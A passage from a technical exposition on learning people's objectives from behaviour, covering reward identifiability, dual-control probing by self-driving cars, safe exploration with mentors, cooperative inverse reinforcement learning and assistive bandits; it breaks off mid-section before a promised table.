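Much of this ambiguity does no harm. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a source of data as a function $f$ from rewards to data, and a use of the reward as a function $g$ from rewards to results, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient for that use if

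$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Controller identifiability applies the same idea to small changes in a plant, requiring that any undetectable difference be harmless. The table gives some results for unlimited data.

| What the learner observes | What stays hidden | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions best | yes |
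| Slightly random behaviour | potential shaping, and how an action's reward depends on its outcome | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards in unreachable situations | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | rewards for impossible events | yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | the scale, and sometimes the relative sizes of rewards | not always |

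Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones if the person makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. The error rate then shows how much better one option is, whereas error-free comparisons show only which is better. The learner has to know the exact form of the noise to use this information.

The "yes" answers hold only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that is early half the time and late the other half, and turns down a walk worth 4. This choice fits a reward of 10 for being early and 0 for being late, but it fits the opposite equally well, since the bus is worth 5 on average in both cases. If the bus becomes early nine times out of ten, it is worth 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second. If the first is correct, an assistant that inferred the second would wrongly tell the commuter to walk. Skalse and colleagues prove that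 this can happen wherever the probabilities of outcomes change. A reward that fits the old data perfectly can then imply any average reward for the affected actions. This problem especially affects assistants, because they change a person's environment as soon as they start to help.

### Watching someone else's control loop

An observer may see only the effects of a controller's actions. Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues study this case in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, motivated by brain recordings, where neither the dynamics nor the objective is known. They model the brain as an optimal linear regulator and show that, without a deadline, an observer can recover only the closed-loop dynamics from records of the state. With one state variable, those dynamics are given by the sum $c = a + bK$ from the previous section.

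Suppose the input has strength 1 and a cost weight of 1, and each deviation shrinks to 38.2% of its size at the next step, apart from noise. The recorded deviations fit a plant with $a = 1$ and a controller that gives the state a weight of 1, but they fit $a = 0.8$ and a weight of 0.76 equally well. Recording the input too would distinguish the two cases, because the gain is −0.618 in the first and −0.418 in the second.

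A known deadline can help even without a record of the input. Near the end, correcting a deviation benefits fewer remaining steps, so the controller corrects less, and how its effort declines depends on its objective. If the final deviation counts as much as earlier ones, the last step leaves 50% of the deviation in the first case and 45% in the second. Geadah and colleagues use such changes to recover both the dynamics and the state weights when the input's effect and its weight in the objective are known.

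Recording the input is not enough if its strength is unknown. The wrong model from the previous section fits both the states and the inputs at a gain of −0.711. An observer who used it would conclude that the controller gives the state a weight of 1, when the true plant implies 1.75. A similar problem affects rewards learned from comparisons. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) find that an inexact model of the dynamics leaves an irreducible bias in the reward, separate from the statistical error.

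The prospects for inferring a person's objective are much better when the dynamics are known and the penalty on the input is fixed. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022) proves that repeated attempts at tasks with deadlines determine the rest of the objective, and that its estimate converges to the true objective as the number of attempts grows. Some attempts must last at least one step more than the number of state variables, and the starting points must be able to lie in every direction from the origin. These are excitation conditions, but the tasks provide the variety, so the person need not behave differently. For example, if a driver always starts parking from straight ahead and nothing pushes the car off line, the attempts never show how much a sideways error matters to the driver.

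### A machine that helps while it learns

In all these cases the observer stands outside the loop. In the following example, made for this text, the learner is inside it. A person and a robot arm are positioning a shelf on a wall. The person wants it at a height $\theta$ of 130 cm, and the robot's estimate $\hat\theta$ is 120 cm. The person pushes the shelf towards the goal with strength 0.1, and the robot pushes it towards the estimate with strength 0.9, so the height $x$ changes at the rate

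$$\dot x = 0.1(\theta - x) + 0.9(\hat\theta - x).$$

The shelf comes to rest where the two pushes cancel, at

$$x^* = 0.1\,\theta + 0.9\,\hat\theta,$$

which is 121 cm. Suppose the robot takes this to be the height the person wants. Its estimate rises from 120 to 121, and the shelf next comes to rest at 121.9. Each round removes only a tenth of the error, so an initial error of 10 cm takes 22 rounds to fall below 1 cm. The more of the work the robot does, the more slowly it learns:

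| Robot's share of the total strength | Rounds until the error is below 1 cm |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 99% | 230 |

The robot learns slowly because it attributes the resting height entirely to the person, when most of it results from the robot's own push. If the robot knew that the person's strength was 0.1, it could subtract its own contribution and infer the right goal after one round, since $(121 - 0.9 \times 120)/0.1 = 130$.

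Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies any measurement error by ten. If each height reading has a standard error of 0.5 cm, an estimate of the goal from one reading has a standard error of 5 cm. With the robot switched off, that standard error would be 0.5 cm, so one reading without the robot's help gives as precise an estimate as 100 readings with it.

If the person's strength $k$ is unknown, a single resting height is not enough even without measurement error. The two pushes balance at 121 cm, so

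$$k(\theta - 121) = 0.9 \times (121 - 120) = 0.9.$$

A strength of 0.1 with a goal of 130 fits this, as does 0.3 with 124 or 0.9 with 122, because a weak push towards a distant goal can have the same effect as a strong push towards a near one.

### Separating the two pushes

One remedy is to record the person's push with a force sensor. At rest, the sensor reads 0.9, which the robot could have calculated from its own push, so readings at different heights are more useful. If the shelf starts at 100 cm, the person pushes with a force of 3 there and 0.9 at 121 cm. The force falls by 0.1 per centimetre and would reach zero at 130 cm, so the robot learns both the strength and the goal. If the robot knew exactly how the shelf responds to force, it could infer both from the motion alone, but it needs the sensor when the weight or friction is uncertain.

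Varying the amount of help works without a sensor. If the robot reduces its strength from 0.9 to 0.1, the shelf comes to rest at 125 cm instead of 121. The second balance of forces is

$$k(\theta - 125) = 0.1 \times (125 - 120) = 0.5,$$

and the two equations together have only one solution, $k = 0.1$ and $\theta = 130$. The price is that the shelf takes five times as long to settle and the person does more of the lifting. Without measurement error, even the slow robot's first two rounds would be enough, because its own changing estimate varies the situation: heights of 121 and 121.9 for targets of 120 and 121 also determine both unknowns. But measurement errors matter much more when the two heights are only 0.9 cm apart than when they are 4 cm apart.

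The robot is part of the person's environment, so varying its help amounts to observing the person in several environments. Cao and colleagues credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh with showing in 2016 that suitably chosen environments make it possible to identify a reward up to scale and a constant, if the reward depends only on the state. Changing the rest of the environment can also distinguish between goals that varying the help cannot. For example, the person may want the shelf at 130 cm, or they may want it level with a window sill that happens to be at that height. No number of rounds at the same wall will settle this, but one round at a wall with a higher sill will.

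These calculations assume that the person corrects every error. Suppose they stop pushing once the shelf is within 2 cm of their goal. The slow robot's error shrinks as before, reaches 2 cm after 16 rounds, and stays there. The robot aims for 128 cm, the shelf comes to rest at 128 cm, and the robot treats this as confirmation that the goal is 128 cm. But any goal from 126 to 130 cm would produce the same data.

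The remaining error is harmless if the person does not mind a 2 cm gap. But they may have given up because pushing against the robot is tiring, which leaves the shelf in the wrong place. Stronger help makes this more likely, since holding the shelf 1 cm away from the robot's target takes nine times as much force at a strength of 0.9 as at 0.1.

As in the living room, the robot can probe. If it deliberately aims for 130 cm, a downward push means that the goal is below 128, and no push means that it is 128 or above. The test halves the range at the cost of a temporary error of up to 3.6 cm. (People who notice that the robot is testing them may exaggerate their pushes to teach it, which would change what a push means.)

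### Goals and mistakes

The remedies also assume that people push a shelf towards the place where they want it. This sounds too obvious to mention, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot establish it. They describe a person as a reward $R$ together with a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the behaviour $\pi$ completely knows only that

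$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Any reward satisfies this when paired with a suitable planner. The person with the shelf may want it at 130 cm and be good at getting what they want, may want it as far from 130 cm as possible and be consistently bad at getting what they want, or may want nothing and push out of habit. Observing more environments does not necessarily help, because the consistently mistaken person can make the corresponding mistake in each. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from an earlier theorem, that for any policy an assistant adopts, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible across all policies and rewards.

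Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not rule out such absurd alternatives. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so a planner and reward together can hardly be much simpler than the behaviour. But a program for the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become a planner that produces it whatever the reward, or a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also adds very little to the program. They expect a sensible explanation to be longer because it has to specify which actions are mistakes. The argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming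 language.

In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong extends the point to an observer who can inspect the agent's internal mechanism. Even an observer who knew every component would not know which ones to call beliefs and which to call preferences. One commenter replied that preferences may only be a way for onlookers to interpret what an agent does, rather than a component of the agent. On that view, an observer who finds no preferences in the mechanism has not missed anything, but still has to decide which interpretation an assistant should serve.

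Another commenter gave the example of hockey teams switching sides for the second period. The commenter argued that this change is much easier to describe if we assume each team is trying to score in a particular goal, and that if people find the idea of preferences this useful, an AI probably will too. Armstrong answered that people may find the idea simple only because they already have a theory of how minds work, and that it is worth investigating empirically whether an AI would find it simple.

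The hockey example gives good reason to expect that a short description of behaviour will contain something like a goal. It does not refute the theorem, because a team that badly wants to lose and always fails would play the same hockey. In practice, we can rule out that team by making the modest assumption that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite. This assumption has to come from outside the data, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but few would dispute it.

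Ordinary mistakes are harder to deal with. The person who leaves the shelf 2 cm too low may be content or worn out, and both fit the assumption that people mostly get what they want. Armstrong suggests adding more specific assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting signal anger. The robot could also ask people what they want, if its designers are willing to assume that people report their wishes more accurately than they act on them.

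### The assumed model of choice

When people compare two stretches of behaviour, the learner has to assume something about the basis of their judgement. The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards in each stretch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each stretch departs from the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results, this regret is

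$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards along the way} + V^*(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the best total reward obtainable from a state onwards.

Suppose an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it moves two steps towards the goal, and in another it moves two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so someone who compares total rewards is indifferent between them. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because in the second the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. Under the regret version of the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the first with 98% probability.

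The choice of model also affects what can be learned from the answers. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. Someone who adds up rewards without error prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing with either prize, so their answers never show whether to gamble. With Bradley-Terry noise, the two prizes can be told apart in principle, because such a person would choose the safe action over the win about once in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble 62% of the time if the prize is 11 and 38% if it is 9, and fewer than a hundred answers would usually be enough to tell these apart.

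Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of every kind, the regret model always identifies a reward function whose best policies are the right ones. The usual model can fail even with noisy answers, because comparing stretches of equal length cannot reveal the constant bonus for dawdling described in the first section. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem in their results for fragments by allowing comparisons between fragments of different lengths. If each stretch is a single step, as in the best-known uses of human feedback to train language models, the usual model also cannot determine the discount factor.

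These proofs assume that people judge by regret, which requires them to recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game in which bad behaviour is easy to spot but the best route is usually hard to find. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted the answers better than the usual model, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. This is good evidence, but only for one small game whose rewards the researchers had explained to the participants beforehand. In tasks where people cannot tell good decisions from bad ones, the regret model may lose its advantage.

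A learner with the wrong model of how people judge can make a serious mistake even if the model fits their answers perfectly. Suppose people on the grid judge by regret and the learner assumes they add up rewards. A step towards the goal has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2, so the learner concludes that the first earns 2 points more. Rewards of 0 and −2 fit this difference and lead the agent to the goal. Rewards of 3 and 1 fit it equally well, but an agent trained on them earns the most by wandering forever.

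## A car that probes other drivers

The robot in the shelf example could test a person by deliberately aiming for a height that might be wrong. A self-driving car can similarly test another driver by edging towards their lane and watching whether they make room. Hu and Fisac use dual control to decide when such a test is worthwhile.

In the main example, the car is trying to overtake a human driver. The driver's preferred lane, left or right, and attentiveness are unknown. An attentive driver makes room for the car, while a distracted one ignores it. The car's objective, which is fully known, is to keep to its intended path with gentle steering and braking and to avoid a collision. The unknowns are therefore part of the dynamics, as the heater's strength was, and the human driver is part of the plant.

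### How the planner works

The planner assumes that drivers are noisily rational, so the probability of an action falls exponentially with its cost to the driver. Suppose the car nudges towards the driver's lane, and the driver can slow down or carry on. (The numbers are made up.) For an attentive driver, slowing down costs 1 and carrying on costs 3, because it risks a crash. Such a driver slows down with probability

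$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-3}} = 0.88.$$

A distracted driver sees no downside to carrying on, so has only a 27% chance of slowing down. If the car initially considers both types equally likely and the driver slows down, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 77%. If the driver carries on, it falls to 14%. But if the car stays well back, neither type has a reason to slow down, and the probability stays at 50%.

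Hu and Fisac treat attention as a matter of degree. They model the driver's action as a weighted mixture of what an attentive driver and a distracted driver would do, and the car has to learn the weights. There is no simple formula for updating the car's estimate exactly beyond one step, so they approximate the behaviour of each type of driver with a Gaussian centred on that type's best action.

The planner then approximates the Bellman equation with a *scenario tree*, which splits at each of the first few steps into sampled futures. These futures differ in the driver's lane preference, attentiveness and random disturbances. On each branch, the planner updates the belief using what the car would observe there. Hu and Fisac illustrate a tree that splits for two steps, then continues for four exploitation steps without splitting. In those four steps, the car uses what it has learned, but the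 planner does not model further learning. Splitting has to stop early because the tree grows quickly. With four branches per split, two splits give 16 futures and six give 4,096.

The car's planned inputs affect both the other driver's predicted reactions and the probabilities of the branches. An attentive driver is predicted to react differently to a nudge than a distracted one, so the car can plan a different continuation for each. If these continuations improve the expected outcome by more than the nudge worsens it, the plan includes the nudge, even though the objective has no bonus for information. The car carries out only the first input of the plan, observes the driver, and plans again at the next step, 0.2 seconds later.

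### The overtaking experiment

Hu and Fisac compared this planner with four others in simulation. They tried several settings of each planner, such as different penalties for near-collisions, and ran 100 trials per setting.

| Planner | How it deals with uncertainty about people | Seconds per decision, one person | Seconds per decision, three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | treats its best estimate as exact | 0.33 | 0.78 |
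| Non-dual tree | plans for several possibilities, but not for learning | 0.18 | 1.37 |
| Game-theoretic | infers which equilibrium the person is following and plays its own part in it | 1.92 | 19.3 |
| Explicit dual | adds a tuned bonus for information | 0.48 | 4.17 |
| Implicit dual (Hu and Fisac) | values information by its effect on later costs | 0.48 | 4.03 |

The implicit dual planner collided in fewer than 15% of trials at every setting, even the least conservative, and offered the best trade-off between collisions and driving cost. The explicit planner could also keep collisions low, but its driving cost was consistently higher. A collision rate near 15% would be unacceptable on a road, so these results are useful mainly for comparing planners. The dual planner was also too slow, taking 0.48 seconds to make each decision when one was due every 0.2 seconds.

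In one trial, the car started out certain that the driver preferred the left lane. The driver actually preferred the right lane at first and switched to the left partway through. The car could still revise its belief because its model allowed preferences to change. The dual planner brought the car up along the centre of the road, where the driver's reactions revealed more about the preferred lane. When the driver switched, the car turned sharply right and avoided a collision. The three non-dual planners also kept replanning, but they all collided because they had learned too little about the driver's preference. The centre of the road also gave the dual planner's car more room to swerve, so better information was probably not the only reason it avoided a collision.

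In another trial, the driver was willing to make room. The dual planner overtook within 6 seconds. The game-theoretic planner stayed behind for all 10 seconds of the simulation because it never learned that the driver would let it pass. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon in cautious regulators. In the same trial, certainty equivalence failed in the opposite way by taking an unsafe path.

### From simulated drivers to people

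The simulated drivers in this experiment followed the same game-theoretic method that the planner used to predict them, so the car's model of them was nearly right. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a different driver simulator, whose settings the car could not access, and added a safety filter that overrides the planner when a collision is imminent. With the filter, the car had no collisions in 50 overtaking trials. Because the planner also anticipated the filter's interventions, its average cost was 19% lower than that of the unfiltered dual planner tuned to avoid all collisions.

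The researchers then tested the planners on 50 recordings of real drivers from Waymo, a self-driving car company. With the safety filter on every planner, the implicit dual planner had the lowest typical cost at 1.35, followed by the explicit one at 1.57 and the others at 1.81 to 1.89. The gap between the two dual planners was not statistically significant. Probing helps even though a recording cannot react. If an attentive driver would have moved over, the lack of a reaction is evidence that this driver is ignoring the car.

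Hu and colleagues also ran five trials per planner with one-tenth-scale cars, and the planner made ten decisions a second. A computer also drove the other car, so these trials tested the hardware but not the model of people.

An earlier study did involve people. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, used explicit dual control, with the objective

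$$H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the belief about the driver, so the first two terms measure the information gained. The last term is the ordinary driving reward, and the researchers chose its weight $\lambda$ by experiment. The car learned to nudge into the driver's lane, brake slightly in front of the driver, and inch forward at an intersection.

Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. In both conditions, probing gave the car a more accurate belief about the driver's state than passive observation did. Attentive drivers kept a greater distance when the car nudged in or braked. When drivers were distracted, the car returned to its lane, braked less or backed away from the intersection. These reactions are better evidence of how people respond than a simulated driver can provide,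 but the participants were in no physical danger and were all between 21 and 26. The study measured how accurate the car's belief was, not how well the car drove, and Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the driver's state is not the final goal.

They also warn that people may dislike being probed, and that probing may make a defensive driver more aggressive, which would change the behaviour the probe is meant to measure. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) raises a similar concern about the person inside an automated car. When the car explains a manoeuvre or asks the driver to get ready to take over, it influences the behaviour it uses to infer the driver's state.

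### More drivers and faster planning

Planners from 2025 and 2026 have made probing faster and extended it to more complicated traffic. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) describes a planner, tested on model cars, that makes ten decisions a second on a small onboard computer. Another way to save time is to use dual control only when it matters. In *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the car used dual control for 8.6% of one merge, accelerating briefly to see whether the other driver would yield, and then switched to a simpler method.

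Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, handle several lanes and several drivers, each of whom is either cautious or aggressive. When the car is ahead of a driver in an adjacent lane and close enough to merge, a cautious driver aims to go slower than the car and an aggressive one aims to go faster. Outside that region, both types drive at their normal speed, and once the car has merged in front, both keep the same distance. The driver's type is therefore an invisible direction for a car that never tries to merge. This is harmless if the car has no reason to merge, but not if it holds back only because it is unsure.

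In one simulation, the car needed to leave a roundabout across the path of another driver. It started to move over, then took the exit if the driver yielded and went round again if not. On a highway, the planner considers up to five nearby vehicles, and a full solution took 0.4 to 3 seconds. A neural network that fixes the easy choices in advance reduced this to roughly 0.3 to 0.65 seconds, which is still too slow for decisions every 0.2 seconds. The simulated drivers also behaved exactly as the planner's model assumed.

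A car that models people's reactions can still make overconfident predictions about them. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) uses a learned model to predict how others will respond to each possible plan. In one simulated merge, two of the rival planners overestimated the chance that an approaching vehicle would yield, and their cars collided with it. The paper's own planner probed the vehicle's response first and completed the merge.

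*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) combines probing with deliberate influence. In its merging example, the first probe makes the driver seem more aggressive, but the driver yields after further probing. The car then concludes that the driver is cooperative, though the driver may only have given way under pressure. That difference matters little for this merge, but it would matter a great deal to a system trying to learn what the driver wanted.

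Hu and Fisac's car estimates the other driver's lane preference to predict the driver, not to satisfy that preference, so it isn't the driver's assistant. By the car's calculation, a nudge that saves it three seconds is worthwhile even if it delays the driver by four. The drivers it delays are mostly the considerate ones, since the car learns that they will make room. Hu and Fisac suggest that their method could be adapted to take other people's interests into account, but their planner optimises only the car's own objective.

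### Tests that cannot be undone

A car can brake to find out whether the driver behind is distracted, but braking is most dangerous when that driver is distracted. Suppose that one driver in ten is distracted, and that braking in front of a distracted driver causes a crash one time in a hundred. Each test then has a one in a thousand chance of causing a crash, and the chance of at least one crash in a thousand tests is 63%. A dual controller accounts for this risk and may decide not to test. A learner that must eventually find the best behaviour in any possible world is less free to skip the test.

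Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents with such a guarantee. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best value obtainable from its current position:

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}.$$

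Here $\nu$ is the environment, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before time $t$. The standard doesn't penalize irreversible mistakes, because the comparison always starts from the agent's current situation. An agent that has permanently damaged itself can still meet the standard by doing as well as its damaged state allows.

The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it stops trying some sequence of actions in a situation that keeps recurring. One possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would give it the maximum reward forever if it tried the sequence once more. In that environment the agent would fall short of the best value indefinitely, which contradicts the guarantee. So it must try the sequence again, and the same argument applies after every attempt.

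Suppose that some sequence of actions has at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it in that situation. The chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. The agent therefore either destroys itself eventually or reaches a point where it no longer can. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act.

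The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring. It does not establish when the disaster would happen. A version for agents that approach optimality only on average has a slightly weaker conclusion. Inq, an agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores in this way and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

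An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs, as exact dual control does, can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never gives a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls below 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46 per step, against 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent stops trying and, like Rothschild's seller, may miss something better.

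Hu and Fisac's car considers only a few facts about a driver and does not need to try everything, so the theorem does not apply to it. Its safety depends on whether its model includes the real dangers and gives them enough weight.

### Letting an adviser take the risky steps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a way to learn in environments with irreversible mistakes. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 each time it is pressed, and the other ends all rewards forever. No learner that starts out not knowing which is which can do well in both possible cases, because it cannot recover from pressing the wrong one. Kosoy lets the learner delegate a decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. If the adviser never presses the button that ends rewards, the learner can tell which button is safe after delegating once.

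Kosoy's learner keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It regularly picks one at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates. Kosoy proves that over a planning horizon of $H$ steps, the regret is at most of order $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations is typically of order $H^{1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth of its previous value, while delegations increase about tenfold.

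The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every situation it must choose a best action with at least some minimum probability. It can otherwise be mediocre, and the learner can come to outperform it. The learner must observe the situation completely, and its finite list of hypotheses must include the true one. Even then a small risk remains, because the learner discards hypotheses that become too improbable and might discard the true one.

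Cohen and colleagues drop the requirement of a finite, fully observed environment. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Eventually it performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely defers. This guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's, since Mentee may never find a better option than those the mentor takes. Both approaches rely on the adviser to avoid disaster through good judgement or at least safe habits. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they are unable to recognise the danger. Such a person is safer as a mentor who acts than as a supervisor who only vetoes the agent's proposals.

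Asking can replace testing when someone already knows the answer and can give it in time. The occupant of the living room could tell the assistant the right temperature. An experienced driver could take over in unfamiliar traffic and show a car which manoeuvres are safe, so the car would not have to find out by crashing. But the experienced driver does not know whether the stranger in the next lane is looking at a phone, and the stranger is unlikely to say. Kosoy's theorem does not cover this case either, because the car cannot observe the stranger's attention. The car still has to test, but it can choose a test that is safe even if it fails, such as signalling and waiting for a gap before it moves.

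## An assistant and a person who share one objective

Hu and Fisac's car learns about other drivers in order to get past them. In an *assistance game*, the machine shares the person's reward, but only the person knows its parameter $\theta$. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues proposed an early version that treats the person as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the person a second player, who can choose actions partly to inform the machine.

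At each step of this game, both players see the state $s$ and choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$. Both then receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ and see what the other did. Both know the robot's prior belief about $\theta$. The robot never sees the reward, so it can learn about $\theta$ only from the person's actions.

A person who shares the assistant's objective has a reason to make their actions informative. The assistant learned nothing from a setting of 21 in the living room, but an occupant who understood its problem could complain at 21 if the ideal is 22 and keep quiet if the ideal is 20. If the assistant knew this code, the total discomfort would be 1, compared with an average of 2 if it had to find out by trying 20. In control terms, the person supplies the excitation, so the assistant no longer needs to probe.

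### Why the person teaches

Finding the best pair of policies for two cooperating players with different information is generally much harder than planning for one player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids most of the extra difficulty by imagining a coordinator who knows everything the two players both know, but not $\theta$. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule $\rho$ that says what to do for each possible $\theta$. The coordinator then faces a partially observed problem of the same kind as Feldbaum's, with $\theta$ as the hidden part of the state:

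$$V_t(s,b) = \max_{\rho,\,a^R}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\big[R(s,\rho(\theta),a^R;\theta) + \gamma V_{t+1}(s',b')\big].$$

Here $b$ is the robot's belief about $\theta$, and $b'$ is its belief after it observes the person's action. An optimal robot can therefore discard the history and keep only its current belief.

Choosing $\rho$ amounts to designing the sensor, which is fixed in Feldbaum's problem. If $\rho$ prescribes the same action for every $\theta$, the robot learns nothing, and if it prescribes a different action for each, the robot learns $\theta$ from a single action. Planning takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible rules. With three possible actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, the coordinator must choose among $3^{10}$, or 59,049, rules at every step.

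In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person who thinks only about their own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, that is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The second choice loses 0.02 on the person's turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

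Making one of each is worthwhile when

$$1 + 50 \ge 92\max(\theta, 1-\theta),$$

which holds for $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the pair earns 69.00 if the person ignores the robot and 69.27 if the person teaches. A robot that knew $\theta$ from the start would bring the total to 69.28. Teaching therefore captures nearly all the value of the missing information, though in this example that value is small.

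The paper proves that acting as well as one can for one's own purposes is generally not the best response to a robot that learns by watching. Most of the methods in the section on shared tasks assume that people act this way. The paper also compares two kinds of demonstration on a simulated grid with 500 random reward functions. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. An instructive one visits the other good spots too, and the robot performs better after watching it. The robot does best when it expects a moderate amount of error from the person. It learns nothing if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfect behaviour, it can't tell apart the many reward functions that predict the same path.

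An optimal pair of policies also requires the two players to agree beforehand on what each action means. The office example doesn't need this agreement, because a robot that takes the demonstration at face value already takes one of each to mean that $\theta$ is one half. The code in the living room does need it, because an assistant could otherwise easily take silence at 21 degrees to mean that all is well.

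### When the person is learning too

People often don't know what they want until they have tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person. In each round the person suggests one of several options, and the robot carries out that option or a different one. The person then experiences the reward, which the robot does not see.

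If the person already knows which option is best and suggests it most often, the robot can simply carry out the most frequent suggestion so far. Its total expected regret then stays finite however long the game lasts. The same strategy can fail badly when the person is still learning which option is best.

Suppose a person orders lunch through the robot. A familiar dish is always worth 0.5, and a new dish is worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest. The person tries the new dish first and then always suggests whichever has been better on average. If the first try is bad, which has a 20% chance of happening, the person next suggests the familiar dish, and the robot orders it if it breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion. The person learns nothing more about the new dish and keeps suggesting the familiar one, and each suggestion strengthens the robot's conclusion that the familiar dish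 is the favourite. The pair then loses 0.3 per lunch on average, forever. This is the same kind of incomplete learning as the seller's, except that the robot's evidence comes from a person who has stopped learning.

A robot that knows the person is learning can fix this, for example by ordering the new dish on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever the person suggests. That gives 100 tries in the first 10,000 lunches, enough for the person to find out how good the dish is, and the share of lunches used for tests keeps shrinking. The robot supplies the excitation by scheduling the tests, and it learns the results from the person's suggestions. Chan and colleagues prove that this approach eventually finds the best option if the person's most frequent suggestion is whichever option has been best so far.

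They also prove that a person who learns poorly alone can be an excellent partner for the robot. One example is a person who repeats the last option if it was good and switches if it was bad. Alone, this person keeps returning to inferior options and loses a fixed amount per round on average. But the robot can infer from each suggestion exactly whether the last reward was good or bad, so it can learn as well as if it saw the rewards.

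In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this simple learner had a regret of 3.5 with a trained robot, while the best unassisted learner had a regret of 3.2. The table shows how much the robot added to the total reward, depending on what it assumed.

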